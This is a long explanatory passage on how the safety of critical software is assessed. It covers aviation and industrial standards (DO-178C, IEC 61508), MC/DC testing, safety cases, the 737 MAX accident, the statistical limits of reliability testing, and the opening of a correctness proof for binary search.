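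Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had understated the uncertainty. Understating the uncertainty is a serious defect in a safety estimate, because a regulator might accept an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 if the true risk could be at worst a few times higher, but reject the same estimate if the true risk could be a hundred times higher.

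In January 1979 the NRC said that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable, a statement that WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, still quotes. At the same time, the NRC (1979) supported wider use of risk assessment in its decisions. These positions are compatible because an assessment can show that one valve contributes far more to the risk than another even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the analysts have not left out something important.

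Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, according to a history by the NRC. The accident restored interest in the method, although it supported the study's account of what could go wrong much more than its numerical estimates.

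### Calculated and observed core damage

The nuclear industry thought the study's estimates were too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared Lewis's findings with reviews by the electricity companies' research institute, concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. Although it defended nuclear safety, it agreed with Lewis's main criticism that the error bounds were too narrow, and put the factor at 13.

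The operating record cannot settle the argument. Three Mile Island is the only large American power reactor whose core has melted, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies 0.25 expected meltdowns over that period and about a 22% chance of at least one. One meltdown is consistent with that estimate and with a rate several times higher. It fits less well with a rate 12 times lower, at which the chance of any meltdown would have been about 2%.

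Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and three units at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, about five times the WASH-1400 estimate. The comparison is loose because WASH-1400 examined American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. The Fukushima meltdowns also shared a cause, a tsunami that flooded backup power equipment across the site. An analyst who treated the reactors' failures as independent would have considered three meltdowns in one week practically impossible.

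In 1989 the NRC published a draft assessment of five American plants that updated and extended the 1975 estimates, and then had outside experts review the draft. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement in its decisions.

### Software in the calculation

Each basic event in a fault tree needs a probability. For a pump, it can come from the failure record of similar pumps, but no such record exists for a design fault in a new program. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can calculate failure probabilities of 10⁻⁹ for redundant hardware only by assuming that the separate parts fail independently. Two computers running the same program share its design faults, so a single fault can make both fail. Some designers try to restore independence by having separate teams write different versions of the program.

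Aviation authorities exclude software errors from the failure probability calculation. The Joint Aviation Authorities judged it infeasible to assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a program after development and testing. Aviation practice instead assigns software a development level, which rises with the harm a failure could do and determines how rigorously its developers must work. A calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a flight-control computer may therefore cover its processors, sensors and power supplies but not errors in its software.

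British nuclear practice does put a number on software, because a plant's risk assessment needs a figure for every protection system. The software-based system at Sizewell B, for example, had a target failure probability of 1 in 1,000. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports the conclusions of a study group that advised on British nuclear safety. The group judged that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and recommended that no safety case (the structured argument that a plant is acceptably safe) should require more. It also rejected claims of extreme reliability that depend on two different programs failing independently.

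Such a limit affects the plant's design. If a single program starts both cooling pumps and the assessors accept a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for it, the program contributes about 95% of the combined risk from program and pumps, so better pumps would make almost no difference. To reduce the risk much further, the designers need a second means of protection that does not depend on the program.

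## What do software safety standards ask for?

Most software safety standards grade software as aviation does, by the worst harm its failure could cause. Engineers call the grade an integrity level, and developers must produce more evidence at higher levels. An airliner's flight-control program therefore gets much closer scrutiny than the program that runs its seat-back screens.

This approach assumes that more demanding development makes software fail less often. The assumption is plausible, but few people have managed to test it.

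### Levels and objectives in DO-178C

Aviation authorities could not readily apply their hardware rules to the software that entered civil aircraft in the 1970s, according to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). RTCA, a US body of manufacturers, airlines and officials that writes technical guidance, published DO-178 for aircraft software in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a manufacturer can ask to use another method, but if it uses DO-178C, it should satisfy every objective for its software's level.

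An objective is a result that developers have to show, such as that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. DO-178C also describes activities for meeting the objectives, but developers may propose alternatives. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics. Some other published counts for the last column are three lower at levels A to D.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
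|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) worked out what each level adds. At Level D, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements match what the aircraft's designers want from it, and that the finished program meets those requirements. Level C adds detailed low-level requirements and checks of the design and source code against them. Level B mainly adds a stricter measure of testing and more independence. Level A adds only two more objectives: a still stricter measure of testing, and a check of any machine code the compiler added that nobody can trace to the source code.

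Traceability means keeping a record that links each requirement to the requirement it came from, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A requirement with no linked code is one the programmers forgot to implement, and code with no linked requirement may do something that nobody asked for.

Independence means that someone other than the author verifies the work. A programmer who misread a requirement would probably misread it the same way when checking the code.

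### Structural coverage

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C, the tests have to execute every statement. At Level B, each decision also has to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

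Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the pilot has selected it (A) and either the landing gear is carrying weight (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | allowed |
| 2 | false | true | false | refused |
| 3 | true | false | false | refused |
| 4 | true | false | true | allowed |

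Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and their outcomes differ. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. Three tests would not be enough, because they form only three pairs and each pair would have to isolate a different condition. If the first two tests differ only in A and the last two only in B, then the first and last differ in both, which leaves no pair for C. In general, a decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

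Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the Level B criterion. If a programmer left out C and wrote "A and B", those two tests would miss the mistake, but test 4 would reveal it.

MC/DC can also miss errors. In an ordinary landing, B and C are both true, but none of the four tests covers that case. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both", the program would pass all four tests with full coverage but block reverse thrust on every ordinary landing. A competent tester working from the requirements would include an ordinary landing anyway, but the coverage figure shows only which parts of the code the tests reached.

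### Formal proof under DO-333

DO-333, a supplement RTCA published alongside DO-178C, lets developers use formal verification for part of this work. They can prove that source code complies with its low-level requirements instead of having colleagues review it, and replace some tests with proofs. For the reverse-thrust decision, a proof would cover all eight combinations of A, B and C, including the ordinary landing. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-333 keeps the objectives for high-level requirements the same but changes how developers can show they have met them.

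Developers who use a formal method first have to justify the assumptions behind each proof and the method's soundness, which means that it never declares a false claim proved. If they replace tests with proofs, they can no longer measure which code the tests reached, so they have to show in other ways that they have verified every requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended code. They still have to run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about a model cannot show that the hardware behaves as the model assumes.

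### Failure rates in IEC 61508

Chemical plants, machinery and many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission, or industry standards derived from it. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which, unlike the DO-178C levels, come with numbers. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the ranges:

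| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

These numbers apply to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the part that acts. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, in the SIL 3 range. If the pressure sensor fails on 0.0001 of demands, the controller's hardware on 0.00005 and the shut-off valve on 0.0003, the total is 0.00045 and the function meets its target.

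That sum does not include the controller's program. Instead, the software part of IEC 61508 lists techniques for specifying, designing and testing programs, and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each level. Formal methods, for example, are "recommended" at SIL 3 and "highly recommended" at SIL 4. The developers follow the SIL 3 recommendations, and the assessors then treat the program as good enough for a SIL 3 function. The second edition of the standard appeared in 2010, and its committees later began work on a third.

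DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate, as Daniels and Tudor point out. Summaries of the standard can obscure this. For example, the table that gives the objective counts above also has a column of failure rates, with 10⁻⁹ beside Level A. That figure is the target for a catastrophic failure condition of an aircraft, and nobody has shown that software that meets the 71 objectives achieves it.

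Carmakers use ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 whose current edition dates from 2018. Its integrity levels run from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers choose a level by grading how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could keep control. A sudden loss of braking would typically get level D. For a level D function, the standard suggests that random hardware failures should cause at most one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. For software, it again recommends methods, including modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level D.

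### Safety cases

The safety case is an alternative to prescribed steps. Developers choose their own methods but must explain why the evidence justifies the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, recommends stating the claim in terms of the physical world. For a radiotherapy machine, the claim should be that no patient receives an excessive dose. A claim that the program computes the beam settings correctly would be easier to establish but would leave out the equipment that produces the beam and the people who operate it. Jackson also wants the case to list every unproved assumption and to be far easier to check than to write. The National Research Council, which recommended a similar approach, suggested that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it.

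Holloway and Graydon tried to write out DO-178C as an argument of this kind. They could reconstruct the claims and the evidence, but for many objectives neither the standard nor its companion documents explained why that evidence was enough. Filling in the reasons afterwards would have been hard, because the committee that wrote DO-178C had largely agreed that its objectives were needed, but much less on why, and least of all on why each objective belonged at a particular level.

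A safety case exposes missing reasons of this kind only if the people who write and review it look for them. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the accident found that the case had missed the danger and was full of errors. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the case largely as paperwork to confirm this.

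Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier for the people who run the aircraft to use. The Nimrod case had failed partly because the people who wrote it started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe, and an argument written that way can look thorough even when it isn't. A regulator can check a list of prescribed steps more easily than a safety case, but completing every step would not prove that the aircraft is safe either.

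### Does a more demanding process lower the failure rate?

Researchers would need in-service failure rates for many programs at each integrity level to test the assumption behind the levels directly. The National Research Council found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often software fails, which development methods work and what certification achieves. American investigators record every fatal car accident, and researchers can compare the records with the cars' designs. Jackson says the evidence on software is lacking partly because no agency does the same for software failures.

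Failure records would be of limited use for the most critical programs, even if someone collected them. John Rushby (2014), a computer scientist at SRI International, points out that developers of such software expect to find no faults after they finish it and no failures in service. If two standards both lead to zero observed failures, counting failures can't show which is better. Rushby proposes judging a standard by how much confidence it justifies that a program has no faults. An assessor who is 99% confident of this, and can justify that figure, can conclude that the chance of the program ever failing is at most 1%, however long it runs.

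In the most direct comparison that the National Research Council cites, a 2001 study, Andy German and Gavin Mooney analysed avionics code that had already been certified at Level A or Level B. They found no discernible difference between the levels in the remaining errors, many of which were serious and safety-related. Since MC/DC is the main difference between the two levels, the council inferred that it does little to reveal serious errors. In a survey the council also cites, 59% of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors, 12% said it never did, and 75% found its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

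These findings are stronger evidence against MC/DC than against integrity levels in general. Levels A and B have 69 objectives in common, so the study could not show whether either is better than Level D. German and Mooney also counted errors in the code, some of which may never cause a failure in flight. But if the most expensive step on the scale makes no visible difference, the burden of proof is on those who claim that each level lowers the failure rate.

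Experience in computer security suggests that development methods do affect software quality, but that the methods a certification scheme requires may not be the ones that help. Microsoft paid many millions of dollars to have Windows 2000 evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for security. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities before it had gone through any such evaluation. Microsoft attributed the improvement to other steps, such as automatic code analysis during development. The figures are Microsoft's own, and a member of the council's committee took part in the work.

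Thomas has the same doubt about IEC 61508. Each higher SIL lowers the target failure rate by a factor of ten, but he knows of no evidence that the extra techniques at each level reduce the actual rate by anything like that much. He doubts that the techniques for SIL 4 would reliably achieve even the SIL 1 failure rate.

The best defence of the standards is the safety record of airliners. Daniels and Tudor report that in almost 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to those standards failed to implement its requirements. They conclude that meeting the standards' objectives has been sufficient.

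Any critic of DO-178C has to account for that impressive record, but it includes little about near misses. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur climbed 2,000 feet without the pilot intending it, because a software flaw let a unit use data from a sensor it had already recorded as faulty. The pilot landed safely, so the event does not count as a loss. The record also cannot show which objectives matter, as the council noted, and 40 objectives might have produced the same record as 71.

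### The Boeing 737 MAX

Daniels and Tudor's claim covers only failures to implement requirements. According to them, the software did what its requirements specified in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

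The error was partly in how Boeing classified the hazard. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the resulting movement. It had tested this movement in a simulator, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor triggers at the same time. Those warnings distracted the crews in the accidents.

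The checks in DO-178C come too late to catch such a mistake, because a separate safety assessment determines the software level and supplies the requirements before the software work begins. Nine months before the first crash, Holloway and Graydon had warned that developers who follow DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. Full MC/DC coverage would have shown that the tests exercised every condition in the MCAS code, and a proof under DO-333 would have shown that the code matched its specification. If the specification calls for nose-down movement whenever one sensor reads high, code that does this would pass both checks.

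Classing the hazard as catastrophic would have helped mainly because the FAA does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, so Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor. The aircraft already had two sensors, and Boeing's revised software compares their readings and keeps MCAS from acting when they disagree.

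## Can testing show that software is reliable enough?

Developers test a program mainly to find and remove faults, but a regulator of safety-critical software wants evidence of how often the finished program will fail in use. Nobody has shown that a given development process leads to a given failure rate, so the direct way to get that evidence is to run the program under realistic conditions and count the failures, ideally finding none.

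### The zero-failure rule

A program with a constant failure rate λ has a probability exp(−λt) of running for t hours without a failure. Suppose it has just done so. A high λ would have made that result unlikely, so a tester can rule out every rate at which a clean run had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left satisfies

exp(−λt) = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, which gives

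λ = 3 / t

If a program runs for t hours without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3/t per hour. After 1,000 hours without a failure, about six weeks, the tester can claim only that the program fails no more than once in 333 hours on average. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a claim of no more than one failure in a hundred million hours requires 460 million hours without a failure, which is the figure Thomas gives. For a system that acts on demand, n demands without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the probability of failure per demand. The same arithmetic applies to the miles that autonomous cars drive without an accident.

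Showing by testing that software meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. There are not enough machines to make this practical by testing in parallel. If a program ran without a failure for the 90 million hours that 1,000 airliners fly in 30 years, that would support a claim of only one failure in 30 million hours, and the aircraft would by then be due for retirement.

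The rule rests on three assumptions. First, test inputs must occur as often and in the same combinations as they will in use. Test drivers on flat roads could have run Volvo's brake software for years without finding the fault that appeared on long hills. Second, the software must stay the same. Failure-free hours before the update that introduced that fault were no evidence about the brakes after it. Third, the testers must notice every failure. In automated testing, a "test oracle", usually another program, decides whether each output is correct, and it can also be faulty. Looking back on two decades of debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that fast, cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible. Doubts about the oracle and the test equipment then matter more than the number of tests, and further tests on the same equipment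 do not remove them.

### Life testing and debugging

Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would wait for the first failure. Their example was a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than aviation's hourly target. One copy on test would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testing ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to 114 years. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper measurement would take even longer.

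Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is software that receives inputs infrequently. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight, and a mistake on any of them counts as a failure. A program that receives one input an hour handles only ten in the same time. If a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 32 years for the hourly program, and to 16 months for a program that receives one input a day. Butler and Finelli expected few real-time systems to benefit, because slow programs usually do more work on each input and someone still has to establish the right answer. But a reactor's protection system, which may face one demand a year, is much closer to this exception than a flight-control computer is.

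In practice, developers repair a program when it fails and then test it again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures seen during this process and uses it to estimate how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One of its programs, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on about 1 in 1,300 after its sixth. In the fitted curve, each repair divides the failure probability by about four.

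To meet the target for a ten-hour flight, A1 could fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a million billion. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in 107 trillion inputs, which would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. (This matches the figure from the zero-failure rule only by coincidence.) For the experiment's five other programs, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are sound only if a curve fitted to six measurements remains accurate at failure probabilities hundreds of billions of times smaller than those measured.

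Real projects show the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed the debugging of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They explained that the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

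These models work well when the required reliability is modest. Littlewood and Strigini reported that testers could often predict reliability accurately, and could tell which models to trust by checking each one's earlier predictions against later failures. The models are much less suitable for safety-critical software because most of them assume that repairs succeed, and a bad repair can make a program far worse. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) points out that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last repair, which means the zero-failure rule applies again.

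### The chance of surviving another t hours

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a program with a clean record is to go on running without failure. They used Bayesian statistics, which start from someone's belief before the test (the prior) and adjust it to fit the result. To represent ignorance, they treated every possible failure rate as equally likely at the start. After t clean hours, each rate λ keeps a weight proportional to exp(−λt), its probability of producing a clean run. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over these weights gives

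P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 99% chance of running for another ten. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion clean hours. This agrees with the zero-failure rule, because the same weights put 95% of the probability on failure rates below 3/t.

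In practice, an engineer who knows a program and its makers has reasons to consider some failure rates much more likely than others. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that their assumption of ignorance was unrealistic, and worked out what a better-informed engineer would have to believe before testing. In one of their examples, the target was an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the program ran for 1,000 hours of testing without failing. The engineer had to put the chance at 46% before the test for the result to raise it to 50%.

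Almost all of that confidence existed before the test began. Anyone who claims very high reliability after a feasible test therefore needs other evidence to justify the claim, and engineers have proposed several kinds.

### Independently written versions

One proposal is to use redundancy, as hardware designers do. Separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification, and a voting device takes the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours. Testers could confirm each version's failure rate with 95% confidence in about five weeks, while confirming the whole system's rate directly would take more than 30,000 years.

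In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli recount that the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, so two average versions that failed independently would fail together on about one input in 2 million. Coincident failures were so much more frequent than the assumption predicted that Knight and Leveson rejected it with 99% confidence. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

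Two versions sometimes fail together because their programmers made the same mistake, but Littlewood describes a subtler cause. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one input in 100 million. But both fail on a hard input with a probability of 1%, so they fail together on one input in 100,000. Adding the second version reduces failures by a factor of 10, while the designers expected a factor of 10,000.

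Some researchers disputed these experiments. The versions also had to fail often for anyone to observe coincident failures, so the results don't show how programs that rarely fail would behave. But a manufacturer who claims that its versions fail independently needs evidence for it, and Butler and Finelli showed that a test without coincident failures could be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures happen once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no coincident failures. A manufacturer who then assumed independence would calculate that a system of three such versions would fail about once in 3 billion hours, a rate some 300 times lower than the true one. Writing several versions probably does make a system more reliable, but nobody can say by how much without testing the whole system for as long as a single program would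 need.

### Proven in use

When software already has a long operating record, IEC 61508 allows developers to use that record as evidence, under the name "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a typical case. A client has logs of about 100 million hours in which an operating system performed a function without failing, and wants to use the system for a SIL 3 safety function. By the zero-failure rule, the record supports a failure rate of at most 3 per 100 million hours, which is well within the SIL 3 range.

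Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument because the hours are not repeated trials of the same thing. An operating system's behaviour depends on the whole sequence of events since it was switched on, including their timing, and the same sequence is very unlikely to occur twice. Restarting doesn't always restore a known state either. Linux, for example, leaves some memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to generate random numbers.

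They also insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. The supplier's records would probably leave this mode out as irrelevant to ordinary use. If the combination occurs occasionally in the new application, the program will fail each time, however long its record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

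They insist on an identical distribution, which is stricter than the mathematics requires. If one future demand in 100,000 is of a new kind and the rest follow the old pattern, an assessor can count every new demand as a failure and add 0.00001 to the bound. That hardly affects a claim of 1 in 1,000. But the assessor has to know how common the new demands will be, and the developers with the jammed software did not know that they depended on the signal. A program can also respond completely differently to a slightly different input, whereas a slightly heavier load on a bridge usually causes only slightly more stress.

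"Proven in use" is most convincing for a function that returns to the same state after every demand, as some reactor protection functions do, because each demand is then a separate trial. The operating record must still come from an unchanged version and include every failure, but most software receives updates long before it has run for hundreds of thousands of hours.

### Belief before testing

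A simple design, a careful team or a proof can justify some confidence in a program before anyone tests it, but that confidence is hard to express as a probability. Few experts could assign a probability to every possible failure rate, but many could commit to one statement, such as being 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues showed how to use one such statement while assuming the worst about everything the expert has not specified. Engineers call this conservative Bayesian inference.

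Before any testing, the worst case is that the system fails on one demand in 2,000 if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong:

P(failure on the next demand) = 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt. Suppose the system handles 50 demands without failing. It can't be failing every time, so the worst remaining possibility is that it fails on about one demand in 50 and was lucky in the test. Reweighting the two possibilities by how likely each was to produce 50 demands without a failure reduces the probability of failure to 0.000573, close to the figure the expert named.

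Fifty demands without a failure would, alone, support a claimed failure probability no lower than 3/50, or 0.06. Testing alone would take about 9,200 demands to give 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 2,000, so in this example the expert's opinion replaces nearly all of them. The method stops the expert from claiming more than that opinion implies, but it cannot show that the opinion was justified. It also never gives a figure below 1 in 2,000, however long the test, because the expert said nothing about smaller probabilities. Bishop and colleagues' figure applies only to the next demand. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, have since derived worst cases for the chance that a program runs without failure in future operation.

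An expert can get below that floor by also stating a probability that the program has no faults, often called the probability of perfection. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good development practice gives evidence for this probability. Practices that prevent or remove faults give reason to think none are left, but they don't indicate how often a remaining fault would cause a failure.

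In the worst case, testing raises the probability that a program is fault-free very slowly. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) gives the example of an assessor who is 50% sure that a program is fault-free and 99% sure that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the assessor can be only 50.5% sure that the program is fault-free, because it might have a fault too rare for the test to reveal. Such a fault would hardly matter for most purposes, so Zhao also studies "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that users can treat the program as perfect.

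The probability of perfection is most useful for a system with a complicated main program and a very simple backup. Suppose the main program fails on one demand in 10,000, and assessors are 99% sure that the backup has no faults. Littlewood makes the pessimistic assumption that a faulty backup fails every time the main program does. The probability that both fail is then

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

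or one in a million. This multiplication also assumes independence, but of a more plausible kind than the multiplication for separate versions. Hard inputs can make two faulty programs fail together, but they cannot make a fault-free backup fail.

The two teams could still share a mistaken requirement. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on the method, therefore adds a term for shared causes of failure. It sets this at 1 in 100,000, which it gives as the lowest figure anyone may claim in the British nuclear industry. With 1 in 1,000 for the main program's failure and 1 in 1,000 for a fault in the backup, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000. Even a perfect backup would reduce this only to 1 in 100,000, because the shared causes would remain.

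### The range that testing can support

Some engineers would prefer to leave software out of the calculation. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how this can mislead designers. In its example fault tree, the top event occurs if a program and a mechanical part that back each other up both fail, or if a third part fails. The mechanical part's failure rate is 1 in 100, and the third part's is 1 in 100,000. If analysts give the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, as they sometimes do, the third part seems to be the only one worth improving. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, which makes them the main problem. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would direct the designers to the right parts.

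Ashmore, who worked at the British government's defence laboratory, also showed that some programs can be tested on a large scale. His test system, which included an automatic oracle, ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it would take less than eight minutes to run the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed to claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is below one in a million. The same equipment could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values in less than a day. If the program keeps no memory of earlier inputs and the oracle is right, this would find every input that the program handles incorrectly.

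Programs that run continuously are much harder to test, because the tester has to accumulate hours of operation. The table shows the failure-free running needed for 99% confidence, assuming a simulator can present one demand a minute.

| Claimed limit, per demand or per hour | Clean demands or hours | Time for the demands | Time for the hours, on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 3 days | 6 months |
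| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 1 month | 5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 10 months | 52 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 9 years | 525 years |

A determined owner could therefore test a nuclear protection system against a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, though this is near the limit of what is feasible. In 1991 a draft guide for British nuclear inspectors treated the same figure as the best that anyone could assume for safety-critical software. When the assessors of Sizewell B settled for 1 in 1,000, the tests they had did not represent real demands closely enough to support a statistical claim. Engineers ran representative tests only after the station had its licence. Littlewood cites these later tests as an example of the 46,000-demand test that 1 in 10,000 requires, but Bishop and colleagues, including Littlewood, credit them with supporting only 1 in 1,000.

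Readers have often attributed to Littlewood and Strigini a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what testing can show. In 2011 they denied having set one and called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. How much a manufacturer can show depends on how simple the program is, how quickly testers can run it and how well they can reproduce its real inputs. A flight-control program is complex and slow to test, and its real inputs are hard to reproduce. Its target is one failure in a billion hours, which is 10,000 times stricter than one in 100,000 hours.

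Butler and Finelli saw only two choices for such systems, and they disliked both. One was to relax the requirement until testing could show that the software met it, and the other was to give up measuring reliability. The designers of Sizewell B could relax their requirement because the station had a second protection system, while aviation authorities gave up measuring the software's reliability.

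## How is a program proved correct?

Testing covers only a sample of a program's inputs, so it cannot show that a flight-control program meets its target. Proving a program correct means reasoning from its text to a conclusion about every input. Binary search is a good example because it is short and programmers often get it wrong. The computer scientist Jon Bentley used to set it as an exercise for professional programmers. According to *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026), about 90% of them still had bugs in their code after thirty minutes of testing and fixing.

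### The program and its specification

Binary search looks for a value t in a sorted list. It compares t with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain t, and repeats. Suppose the list A has n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1. The part still to be searched starts at position low and stops just before position high.

```
low = 0
high = n
while low < high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
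    if A[mid] = t:  return mid
    if A[mid] < t:  low = mid + 1
    otherwise:      high = mid
return "absent"
```

To find 20 in the list 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, the program first checks position 2. The 12 there is too small, so low becomes 3. Position 4 holds 31, which is too large, so high becomes 4. The program then finds 20 at position 3.

The specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the program starts, which here is that the list is sorted. The postcondition is what must be true when the program finishes. Here, if the program returns a position, t must be at that position, and if it returns "absent", t must not be in the list.

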